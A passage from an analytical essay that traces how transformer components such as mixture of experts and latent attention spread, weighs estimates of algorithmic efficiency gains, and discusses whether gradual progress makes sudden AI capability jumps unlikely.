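Memory was another obstacle. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token, but serving even one person requires enough memory for all 671 billion. A company that serves thousands of people at once can share that memory among them, while doing only as much arithmetic for each token as a much smaller model would need. The design became more attractive as more people used each model.

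Mistral's Mixtral made mixture of experts popular among open-weight developers at the end of 2023, and DeepSeek-V3 followed a year later. In jianyuh's list of 16 notable models from late 2025, at least ten use the method. In Raschka's gallery, 71 of the 93 models from 2026 use it, including all 28 with at least 500 billion parameters. Mixture of experts took eight years to become the usual choice, about twice as long as RMSNorm.

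### Latent attention and its rivals

Only 28 of the 93 models use latent attention, but 19 of the 28 largest do. Size seems to affect the choice even within one company. The Indian developer Sarvam released two models on the same day in March 2026, one with 30 billion parameters and grouped-query attention, the other with 105 billion and latent attention. Tencent switched to latent attention between April and August. Its older model has 295 billion parameters and needs 320 KiB of cache per token, while the newer one has 770 billion and needs 93 KiB.

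American developers made six of the nine very large models without latent attention. Thinking Machines Lab made two, and Meta, NVIDIA, Reflection and the open research project Marin made one each. The only American entry of this size with latent attention is a version of Kimi K3 that the company Fireworks trained further. Chinese developers mostly use latent attention, although Xiaomi and StepFun do not.

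The American models save memory in other ways. Meta's model uses sliding windows in 46 of its 62 layers, Reflection's uses them in 43 of 52, and NVIDIA's replaces most of its attention layers with a recurrent design called Mamba-2. So developers agree that ordinary attention in every layer uses too much memory for long texts, but they disagree on the remedy. Their choice seems to depend partly on whose work they follow most closely. The gallery is not enough to confirm this, because Raschka selects the entries and several, including five from Moonshot, are new versions of one design.

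### How much agreement proves

If many developers choose the same components, it is tempting to conclude that these components are the best available. How strong that evidence is depends on whether they chose independently. Suppose a team that compares two components picks the better one with probability $p = 0.6$. If $n$ teams decide independently and all pick the same one, the odds that it is really better are multiplied by

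$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

If 20 teams chose independently and each choice contributes a factor of 1.5, the combined factor is about 3,300. If 19 of them copied the first, it is only 1.5. The spread of the LLaMA recipe is closer to the second case, because many teams adopted the whole design and few published a comparison of its parts.

Nor does LLaMA's own success say much about its architecture. The 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the parameters, but it had trained on a trillion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* separates the two influences in models with about a billion parameters, trained on 350 billion tokens:

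| Training data | Architecture | Average on the main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | GPT-3 style with ALiBi | 57.8 |
| The Pile | Falcon | 56.6 |
| RefinedWeb (filtered web text) | GPT-3 style with ALiBi | 59.8 |

Better data raised the model's score by two points, while the new architecture lowered it by more than one. The developers attribute most of the loss to multi-query attention, which had made the model smaller, but they valued the architecture for its speed. An architecture can therefore spread because a model that uses it is popular for its data.

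Agreement among developers shows that the components work together at large scale and have no serious hidden flaw, since dozens of teams have trained such models and millions of people use them. It also makes it less likely that developers have missed a large improvement that is easy to find. They compete, so one that could train an equally good model for half the money by changing one component would have a strong reason to do so. An improvement of 1 or 2 percent could go unnoticed for years, because few teams run tests that would detect it.

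Conditions also change after a design choice becomes standard. The original LLaMA handled 2,048 tokens, and many 2026 models handle a million. *Cracks in the Foundation* (2026) tests design choices on which recent models still differ, such as normalization placement, grouped-query attention and sliding windows. It finds that these choices affect how well a model adapts to longer texts, which a comparison at 2,048 tokens would not have revealed.

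Rotary embeddings were once close to universal, but a growing share of models leave them out of some or all attention layers. At least 6 of the 45 models in Raschka's gallery from the first half of 2026 do this, compared with at least 18 of the 48 from July to November, including models from Meta, Moonshot, Mistral and NVIDIA. Most of these have no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. Three models from Thinking Machines Lab use a learned bias based on the distance between tokens, an approach dating back to T5 that rotary embeddings had displaced.

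### What closed models hide

The early dates in the table cover the leading models of the time because the developers of GPT-3, Gopher and PaLM published their designs, even though the models were closed. In March 2023, OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 without disclosing the model's architecture or size. From then on, the dates for first use near the largest size show only the first use that a developer made public, and the largest known model may be far smaller than the largest that exists.

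The true lags may therefore be shorter than those in the table. Google researchers developed grouped-query attention, and Google could have used it in its own models before Meta did. Closed models can also be ahead of open ones by a year or more. Google disclosed in February 2024 that Gemini 1.5 was a mixture of experts, when most new open-weight models were not.

The use of FlashAttention is hard to trace even in open models. It does not change what the network computes, so the released weights do not show whether it was used, and the only evidence is what developers write about their training software.

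The table also leaves out anything a closed laboratory invented and kept to itself. OpenAI's clipped version of SwiGLU became public only in August 2025, when the company released the gpt-oss weights. OpenAI has not said how long it had used the method before then. DeepSeek adopted the clipping in V4 eight months after the release.

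## How much training efficiency the components added

A component can be in nearly every new model and still save very little training compute. Researchers measure the saving by comparing how much compute two designs need to reach the same performance. The ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model with the old component reaches a given loss after $10^{20}$ FLOPs and a model with the new one reaches it after $5\times10^{19}$, the gain is 2.

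This ratio can depend on the size of the training run, so Gundlach and colleagues define it as a function $f(C)$. Training the new design with compute $C/f(C)$ gives the same performance as training the old design with $C$. If a component always halves the compute needed, $f$ is 2 everywhere. A scale-dependent change helps little or even hurts in small runs, but helps more as runs get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example in which a mixture of experts improves training efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at $10^{20}$ FLOPs and 4 at $10^{25}$.

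The growth comes from differences in how fast the loss falls. For well-tuned models of increasing size, the loss roughly follows

$$L(C) = L_0 + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $L_0$ is the loss that remains because text is never fully predictable, and $A$ and $\alpha$ depend on the design. Setting the losses of the old and the new design equal gives

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_{\text{old}}/\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

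If two architectures have equal scaling exponents, the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for modern transformers. With those exponents, the gain grows as $C^{0.28}$, where $C$ is compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the gain by 1.9.

### Swapping one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, changed one thing at a time and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version achieved.

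| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Post-norm to pre-norm, both with RMSNorm | 1.87 |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum to AdamW, a version of Adam | 1.67 |
| Sines and cosines to rotary embeddings | 1.44 |
| GELU to SwiGLU | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm, both with pre-norm | 1.09 |
| One common learning-rate schedule to another | under 1.05 |

None of these reaches 2. The model was also tiny, and its vocabulary of 50,257 tokens took up roughly nine tenths of the parameters, so most of these changes affected only a small part of the network.

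The gains shrink further in combination. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer that goes back to GELU, post-norm with LayerNorm, sine and cosine position encodings, and an older learning-rate schedule. If the individual gains multiplied, the modern version would need 3.55 times less compute. Curves fitted to models of many sizes give a factor of 1.33, while a comparison of individual training curves gives 2.7. Both are below 3.55, but the true value is uncertain by a factor of two.

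The paper also compares the modern transformer with an LSTM. The gains from the individual changes multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the measured gain from all of them together was 7.9. Most of that 7.9 must come from replacing the LSTM, because the four later changes contribute only a factor of 1.33 by the same method.

Gundlach and colleagues explain the shortfall with the analogy of a modern car fitted with a Model T engine. The old engine may perform worse there than in the original car because the other parts do not suit it, in which case the test exaggerates how much the new engine improved on it. Removing one component from a finished design has the same problem. If a developer instead adds changes one at a time and compares each version with the last, the gains do multiply to the total, but the gain credited to each change depends on the order in which the changes were added.

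Gundlach and colleagues trained both transformers at sizes from 1.6 to 29 million parameters to find out whether the gains grow with scale. The scaling exponents were 0.093 for the modern version and 0.089 for the Retro one. They treat these as practically equal, which would make the four changes worth about the same at any scale. Taken literally, though, the small difference would raise the gain by a factor of 1.8 over a millionfold increase in compute, which is modest but larger than the 1.33 they measured.

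### Replacing the LSTM

The LSTM fell behind much faster. To reach a loss of 5.3 it needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to $1.3\times10^{22}$ FLOPs, their figure for the compute budget of a notable model in 2023:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 |
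| Better balance of parameters and training data | 3.7 |
| Mixture of experts and the small changes together | 2.6 |
| All combined | about 3,360 |

The second row covers a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any extra compute for a larger model, so that with ten times the compute, a developer would train a model with 5.4 times the parameters on 1.9 times the data. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that the two should grow about equally. Following the 2020 recommendation wasted little compute in small runs and more in large ones.

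Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, replacing the LSTM accounts for 72 percent of the total gain, the better balance for 16 percent, and everything else for 12 percent. About three quarters of that 12 percent comes from using a mixture of experts, which an estimate from the literature credits with a factor of 2.

The 352 figure assumes that the curves hold for five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which used less than $10^{17}$ FLOPs according to the research organization Epoch AI. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 would become 485 or 35,860, even with the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOPs unchanged. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers but very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. But the training passages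 were only 128 tokens long, which may have hidden the LSTM's trouble using information from far back in a text. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in all these tests, so their large share is more certain than the exact multiple.

### The estimate of 22,000

In 2024, Ho and colleagues had estimated much faster progress in language-model training. Using a statistical model fitted to data on hundreds of language models, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI now gives their estimate as a factor of 3 per year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 64.

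The small-scale experiments account for far less than this. Gundlach and colleagues get only about 76 when they add published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better tokenizers to their figure of 7.9, which is too small by a factor of 290. Their figure for 2023 compute, 3,360, is too small by a factor of 6.5. The remaining difference could come from data, errors in the exponents or many small changes that they did not test.

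Most of the gap therefore seems to come from scale. Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over this period, and the statistical model assumed that efficiency improves with time alone. Steven Byrnes shows in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* how this can mislead. Suppose developers had switched from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trained larger models. If the transformer's advantage were ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 ones, this method would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms after 2018, although the algorithms had stayed the same.

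A reader of Byrnes's post replied that the data include models of different sizes from the same years, so the statistics could in principle separate the effect of time from that of compute. But the two rose together so closely that the data separate them poorly in practice. Epoch AI, for which Ho wrote the article, accepts that its earlier estimates mostly ignored scale dependence. It also mentions Parker Whitfill's criticism that the model assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Gundlach and colleagues note that correcting for this kind of bias might lower the estimate by about a factor of ten.

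Even a correct measurement of efficiency gains depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

### Better data or better models

Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed, but an experiment from September 2026 varied both the text and the model recipe. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose one published recipe and one public text collection. They trained models on combinations of these with up to $10^{19}$ FLOPs and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice.

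| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe only (GPT-2 to OLMo 2) | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Data only (OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb) | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Both | about 15 | 1.57 |

OpenWebText contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, while UltraFineWeb is filtered from a much larger crawl of the web. The two separate gains multiply to 44, so the combined gain again fell well short of their product. The components alone also contributed less than the 3.7, because a recipe includes the optimizer, the initial weights and the learning-rate schedule.

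The benchmarks probably favored improvements in data. They consist mainly of questions in ordinary English prose, and filtered educational text prepares a model well for those. Models trained on the Pile, which includes patents, program code and legal opinions, scored lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The results were also noisy. At the largest budget, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored below GPT-2's, although it had a lower loss on held-out text. The experimenters mainly tuned the peak learning rate, and they warn that the true uncertainty is larger than their error bars.

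The right amount of data filtering also depends on scale. A small model has little capacity and benefits from strict filtering, but a large one trained on strictly filtered text may run out of text and have to repeat it. The experimenters think that work on models mattered mainly because it made larger runs possible, by preventing training failures and memory shortages, and that runs of $10^{19}$ FLOPs are too small to benefit much from this.

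*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) attributes some of the apparent gain from data to using it better. GPT-2 was probably trained on the same text ten times or more, whereas later replications were trained on a larger collection once. Gundlach guesses that, for a fixed amount of text, better data quality alone improved training efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4.

### Speed records for GPT-2

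A public contest provides a more detailed record of small improvements. Contestants train a network to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 GPUs. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* lists a starting time of 45 minutes, set by Andrej Karpathy's code for the smallest GPT-2. By January 2025 the record had fallen to about 3 minutes, and later that year it reached 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By then the winning design had rotary embeddings, query-key normalization, squared ReLU and attention windows that lengthen during training, along with the Muon optimizer.

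Gundlach analyzed the records up to early 2026 and found a total speedup of about 30 times. Nearly all of it came from doing less arithmetic. Better use of the hardware contributed only a factor of 1.1, but Karpathy's starting code already had FlashAttention and other optimizations. Architecture changes made up the largest share. The great majority of records beat the previous one by a modest factor.

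A 30-fold gain over the seven years since GPT-2 is about 1.6-fold a year. The contest itself took less than two years, so the yearly rate depends on whether contestants were inventing methods or adopting known ones. Rotary embeddings and squared ReLU date from 2021, which supports counting from 2019. At this rate, progress from 2019 to 2023 would have been 6.8-fold, compared with the 2.85-fold predicted from the experiments on components and scaling. Gundlach suspects both that the experiments missed some useful changes and that contestants tuned their methods too closely to one small task. However, the gains were only slightly smaller on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

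Further progress on such a fixed task can take a lot of compute. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described two AI agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which only the optimizer and related settings may change. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, their best result needed 2,930 training steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

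The cost of training the largest GPT-2 fell even more. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that OpenAI paid about $43,000 for it in 2019 and that a newer program, nanochat, now beats its benchmark score for $73. Byrnes suggests a rough way to split this 600-fold reduction:

| Source | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms, including architecture | 5 |
| Better use of the hardware | 2.5 |
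| Better data | 8 |

The factors are guesses. Byrnes chose them to see whether modest algorithmic progress could be consistent with a 600-fold fall in cost, and found that it could, without a 600-fold improvement in the network.

### What the laboratories report

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes faster progress. He writes in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that every leading AI company regularly finds "compute multipliers", often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. He guessed that their combined effect was about a factor of 4 a year. Reaching that with multipliers of 1.2 alone would take seven or eight of them every year.

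If training efficiency improved by a factor of 4 every year, seven years of work on transformers would improve it by a factor of about 16,000. Some readers replied to Byrnes that Amodei meant only the rate in 2025. Byrnes accepts that earlier progress may have been slower but still reads the passage as implying a factor of at least 3,000, which he finds implausible. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself, come to less than a factor of 10. Within that total, mixture of experts contributes perhaps a factor of 3, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested contribute less than 1.5, and other tricks contribute about 2. Byrnes separately counts methods for long contexts, optimization for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities such as step-by-step reasoning. There is no reliable estimate of the gain from long-context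 methods.

Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some hardware progress twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but communication between them lowers utilization from 60 to 40 percent. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60 percent, which makes the system 1.5 times as fast, and they may record this as a multiplier. The company now has twice its original useful compute, but multiplying the doubling of chips by the engineers' 1.5 would give three times.

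Reported utilization supports Byrnes on this point. A comment on the post lists 30 percent for a 2019 system on a single GPU, 46 percent for PaLM in 2022, 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 in 2024, and 39 percent for Llama 4 in 2025. Most of the engineering, like the newer versions of FlashAttention, kept utilization from falling.

The criticism is fair only if someone multiplies Amodei's figure by hardware growth. Amodei includes new hardware and more efficient ways of running a model among the things that shift the curve, and says an older estimate of 1.68 a year left them out. His figure of 4 is therefore closer to the rate at which the cost of a given capability falls than to a gain from components.

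Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since made a stronger claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, including some of the most capable models available. Anthropic has clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

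Anthropic can measure its own methods at full scale, so this is better evidence about recent totals than any experiment with 29 million parameters. It is consistent with small gains from components, because a large total can come from elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that reasoning models alone were worth about ten times the pretraining compute. Davidson also guesses that companies compare their methods every few months. If so, an old scale-dependent change like the LSTM's replacement would inflate the companies' figures very little.

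Epoch AI's best guess is that all progress in training methods and data raises training efficiency by a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. Over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, that would compound to a factor of about a million. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that the differences between the two architectures could explain a gain that large, and attributes most of it to better data and to a few changes whose value grew with scale.

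### Benefits that FLOP counts leave out

Every compute-equivalent gain from experiments comes from comparing two successful training runs. If the old design never reaches the target loss, the gain has no finite value. Pre-norm's gain of 1.87 comes from a network with only a few layers, and even the largest model in the scaling tests had only 16. Post-norm diverged at 192 layers in the *LayerRoPE* tests, and extra compute would not have helped it. Query-key normalization is also useful mainly in runs that would otherwise fail.

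These measurements also leave out long contexts. Gundlach and colleagues trained on 128-token passages and expect the value of rotary embeddings to depend on length. The 2026 experiment on data and recipes used 2,048 tokens. Neither could measure the benefit of a method that lets a model process a million tokens. If the older design would run out of memory at that length, there may be no meaningful efficiency ratio between the two.

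FLOP counts also don't measure how fast a chip performs the operations, which is mainly what FlashAttention improves. Measuring training time or cost would capture that gain, but researchers would then have to separate it from progress in hardware.

Measures of training efficiency leave out the cost of running a model, which is the largest omission for some components. If a company spends as much on running a model as on training it, halving the running cost saves as much money as a compute-equivalent gain of 2. Grouped-query and latent attention mainly reduce running costs.

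## Whether piecemeal change makes sudden capability jumps less likely

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of 38 trends in the history of technology, measures a sudden jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It counts 10 to 100 years as a moderate jump and 100 years or more as a large one. Neither the transformer itself nor any component that developers adopted from 2018 to 2025 comes close to even a moderate jump.

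### Converting gains to years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives a worked example. A metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed time is subtracted, a century without progress followed by a century's worth all at once does not count as a jump.

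For AI, a suitable metric is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of $G$ a year, a method that suddenly multiplies efficiency by $g$ is worth

$$\text{years} = \frac{\ln g}{\ln G}$$

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year for the compute budgets of notable models. If algorithms improve threefold a year, $G$ is 12.3. The table also gives $G$ for algorithmic improvement of 1.3-fold a year (roughly Byrnes's estimate for the core learning algorithm since 2018) and tenfold a year (Epoch AI's guess for all training methods and data).

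| Gain in efficiency | Algorithms improve 1.3-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 11 months | 7 months |
| 352 (LSTM to transformer at 2023 compute) | 3.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Needed for a ten-year jump | 19 million | 80 billion | $10^{16}$ |

The figure of 352 also overstates how much changed in 2017, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this advantage was about 77 at 2017 compute budgets, which is 1.7 years of progress at the middle rate.

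The size of a jump depends heavily on the metric. If training efficiency is the only metric and it normally improves 1.3-fold a year, a 14-fold gain is a ten-year jump, and the transformer's 77-fold gain is a jump of almost 17 years. Similarly, AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive but not clearly ahead in cost-effectiveness. Effective compute is a better guide to capability than training efficiency alone because a laboratory can reach the same performance with better algorithms or with more chips.

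AI Impacts found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of the 38 trends it studied and one of at least a century in 15. These shares overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts mostly chose trends where it expected to find one. Even so, the average trend had only about one large and clear jump per thousand years. Neither of the two AI cases showed a ten-year jump. One covered the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other covered image recognition in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won the field's main contest, although only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

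AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump near human-level AI is more likely than this low base rate implies. But a ten-year threshold suits slow technologies better than AI, where even a five-year jump would require a 280,000-fold gain at the middle rate. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, uses a two-year threshold, which he equates with a roughly 400-fold increase in effective compute. That threshold is more useful for AI, and a replacement as valuable as the transformer would come close to meeting it.

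### Small gains and many searchers

The simplest reason to expect no jump is that the measured gains were small and came at different times. In tests by Gundlach and colleagues, post-2017 changes together made the transformer 1.33 to 2.7 times as efficient. If one laboratory had introduced them all on the same day, the jump would have equaled six weeks to five months of progress. A two-year jump would take 28 simultaneous changes that each improved efficiency by a factor of 1.2, and their gains would have to multiply in full, which they usually don't.

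However, a run of small gains is weak evidence about how often large ones occur. If one change in 50 produced a 100-fold gain, a sample of seven components would include no such change 87 percent of the time. Amodei describes a similarly uneven pattern at AI companies, with many gains of about 1.2-fold and a few of about 10-fold.

A better argument is that sudden jumps are less likely when many people are already looking for improvements. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo and other AI researchers and forecasters about how often a small idea has a large effect, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that it generally takes a lot of work to make something valuable. The more people have already searched an area, the more work a big further improvement is likely to take. He considers this an extremely strong regularity in big industries such as machine learning and semiconductors. The Wright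 brothers could get ahead of everyone else because hardly anyone was trying to build airplanes, since the first ones were worth little.

Christiano explains the sudden progress of computer Go in a similar way. Before DeepMind built AlphaGo, small teams and individual programmers wrote the best Go programs, so a large laboratory could jump ahead by spending much more. Nobody can easily do that in language modeling now, since several companies already spend billions of dollars on it.

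Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of a rapid takeoff in AI, accepts that inventions often take a lot of work, but not that they must cost $100 billion or that several companies must profit from weaker versions first. He says some inventions need only 20 or 200 people, and he thinks groups of core researchers often work poorly beyond about 50. In the same discussion, Rob Bensinger added that even a perfectly efficient market cannot take account of facts that nobody has discovered. If a short route to much better AI exists, competition does not guarantee that someone has already found it.

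Rohin Shah replied that a pattern can be informative even if nobody knows its cause. If new discoveries have rarely had an immediate large effect in other fields, that is a reason to expect the same in AI. Shah starts from a probability of about 5 percent and sees no feature of AI that should change it much. He would reconsider if general intelligence turned out to be different in kind from what neural networks already do. Yudkowsky thinks it is, and this accounts for much of their disagreement.

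The history of components supports Christiano on ideas that are easy to test. Several teams thought of sharing keys and values among groups of heads at about the same time, so no company could have kept that advantage for long. But the laboratories work from similar recipes, and a test with a fixed recipe tends to reject designs that need a different one. This makes them much less likely to find a very different design than the same number of teams searching independently.

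### Poor first versions

A new technology usually works badly at first. In the 2021 discussion, Ajeya Cotra summarized Christiano's view using the Wright Flyer and GPT-1 as examples. Both were weak prototypes, and the large effects came after years of investment. Greenblatt makes the same argument about a possible successor to today's language models. Early versions of the successor would be inefficient, so they would probably first become useful on very large computers, and developers could combine them with existing models. Each of these steps would show up as ordinary progress before the new method was complete.

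The transformer fits this description fairly well. Researchers had added attention to recurrent translation networks three years earlier, and the 2017 model beat the best previous system by about two BLEU points. Linear attention also fits, because MiniMax abandoned an early version before Moonshot used a better one in Kimi K3.

Bensinger disputes that this is a law. The power of a first version depends on how the technology works, and the first atomic bombs could already destroy cities. A weaker predecessor also doesn't necessarily give much warning. Yudkowsky points out that *Homo erectus* came before modern humans but appeared very late in evolution. If the 3.8 billion years since life began were compressed into the 70 years of AI research, the 2 million years since *Homo erectus* appeared would last about two weeks.

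AI Impacts argues that evolution was not selecting for the things humans now do best, such as science, so the sudden rise of human technology need not reflect a sudden improvement in the traits evolution was selecting for. AI developers do select for useful abilities, and they can sell a model that has only some of them. This makes weak first versions more likely to appear in public, but it doesn't show how many months would pass before a strong one followed.

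### A record that starts after the transformer

The period from 2018 to 2025 begins just after an architecture replacement, so it leaves out the largest change in the data. Gundlach and colleagues look further back and describe long periods of refinement alternating with rare architectural transitions. They suggest that future progress may likewise depend on new architectures. However, their measurements include only one such transition, which is too few to estimate how often transitions happen.

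Suppose replacements come at random, once every 12 years on average. The probability of none in eight years is

$$e^{-8/12} \approx 0.51$$

so a quiet period of this length would occur about half the time. Even if replacements came once every four years, it would still happen 14 percent of the time. Only rates faster than about one in 2.7 years would make eight quiet years a less than 5 percent event.

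Eight years without a replacement therefore shift a reasonable forecast only slightly. Suppose a forecaster initially considered two rates equally likely, one replacement every 12 years and one every 50. Eight years without a replacement are 1.7 times as likely under the slower rate, so the probability of that rate rises from 50 to 62 percent. The probability of a replacement in the next five years falls from 22 to 19 percent.

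The calculation assumes a constant rate, but the number of researchers and the compute available to them have grown greatly. If that growth tripled the rate of discovery, from one replacement in 12 years to one in four years, the probability of a replacement in the next five years would be 71 percent. The rate could also fall, because the easiest ideas may already have been found.

More compute could also make a replacement more abrupt, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If developers had kept using LSTMs and discovered the transformer only now, with $10^{26}$ FLOPs available, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted would put its advantage at about 4,300, equivalent to 3.3 years of progress instead of 1.7. This estimate extends the curves far beyond any measurement. Even so, the jump would grow slowly with scale, since each tenfold increase in compute adds only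 about three months.

Christiano doubts developers would have waited that long. He thinks they would have noticed that larger LSTMs brought little benefit and looked for something else. LSTMs with attention were already popular before 2017. He agrees that a jump would follow if researchers had far more compute than their methods could use and someone then found a method that could use it, but he expects this situation to become less common as a field grows.

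A large gap could still build up if the better method looks worse in small tests. Gundlach and colleagues warn that some algorithms may hurt performance at small scale but improve it at large scale. Researchers with small budgets would discard such a method, and only a company willing to risk a large run would discover its value. This weakens the argument based on the number of researchers searching, because few of them can run the necessary test.

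### How much novelty is needed

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that needing a new paradigm wouldn't necessarily put human-level AI far away, contrary to what some skeptics say. He asks how far back in the history of AI the new method would have to branch off. In his view, it would probably still use neural networks and deep learning, and it might branch off only at the transformer.

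Alexander estimates the waiting time with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted $a$ years will probably last about as long again. In its usual form, the probability that no successor arrives within another $t$ years is

$$\frac{a}{a+t}$$

The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine more years, with a 25 percent chance of one within three. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25 percent chance of one within about five. Alexander thinks progress may be faster than this, because there are more researchers than before and he expects their work to speed up further once AI can contribute.

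Lindy's law is crude, since it uses only the age of the current paradigm. But it gives a 36 percent chance of a successor to the transformer within five years, close to the 34 percent implied by assuming one replacement every 12 years. Neither estimate supports treating the transformer's long run as evidence that developers will keep it.

A successor to the transformer might also have an effect sooner. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up. Laboratories already have the chips now, so they could train a very large model with a promising new method almost at once.

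This could produce a jump, but Alexander expects the overall trend to continue. While larger language models keep improving, companies have little reason to risk money on something else. If the improvement stops, he expects them to try the alternatives they already know about, and progress to resume at about the same rate. He gives little reason for the rate to stay the same. A method that arrives after a pause, with years of unused compute available, could just as well catch up quickly or overshoot the old trend.

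### Byrnes's reversal

Steven Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from the small gains since 2018. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes an old disagreement about machine learning. Some people think that researchers working on a method soon get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. Others expect a long series of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by several orders of magnitude.

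Byrnes thinks language models support the first school, because he estimates that later improvements to the core learning algorithm yielded less than a tenfold gain. If the next paradigm follows the same pattern, it will have little room left to improve soon after someone finds the central idea. At a threefold improvement per year, a 1,000-fold gain would take more than six years and a tenfold gain about two. With fewer improvements left to find, less time would therefore pass between a weak first version and a powerful one.

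The argument is a useful warning against reading small gains as proof of a gradual future. But an efficient architecture doesn't by itself make a capable model. The transformer was close to its best efficiency early on, and GPT-1 was still weak because its developers had yet to collect the data and compute for a strong model. Byrnes therefore needs two further assumptions that the history of the transformer doesn't support. He expects the next paradigm to get its abilities without relying on training data, and to need very little compute to reach human-level intelligence.

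Byrnes does not consider the analogy strong evidence, and he notes that image recognition may have progressed differently. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, which fits the second school better. Byrnes's premise would also fail if the much higher estimates of recent progress in training methods, such as Epoch AI's, mostly reflected better learning algorithms rather than better data.

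Byrnes and Greenblatt have debated this. Greenblatt argues that weaker versions would come first. Byrnes replies that few people would notice them, because they would do nothing that existing models can't do. Once a version did something impressive, he expects that superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of further research. Greenblatt answers that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers needed many years to get from the first ideas to today's systems.

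Greenblatt also estimates that AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, needed 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level to far above the best humans. At normal rates of growth, that is 1.4 to 2.3 years of progress. A company with idle chips could make the same progress faster, but it would need a great many of them.

Greenblatt gives about a 10 percent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a new paradigm or a large algorithmic advance causes a jump equal to at least two years of progress. He raises this to about 20 percent for any time before AI far exceeds human ability. He gives only about a 3 percent chance that a small team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. He describes these numbers as rough, and they rest more on judgment than on a model. They are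 still more informative than "unlikely" or "possible", because they show that someone who expects mostly gradual progress can take jumps seriously.

### Gradual design and gradual performance

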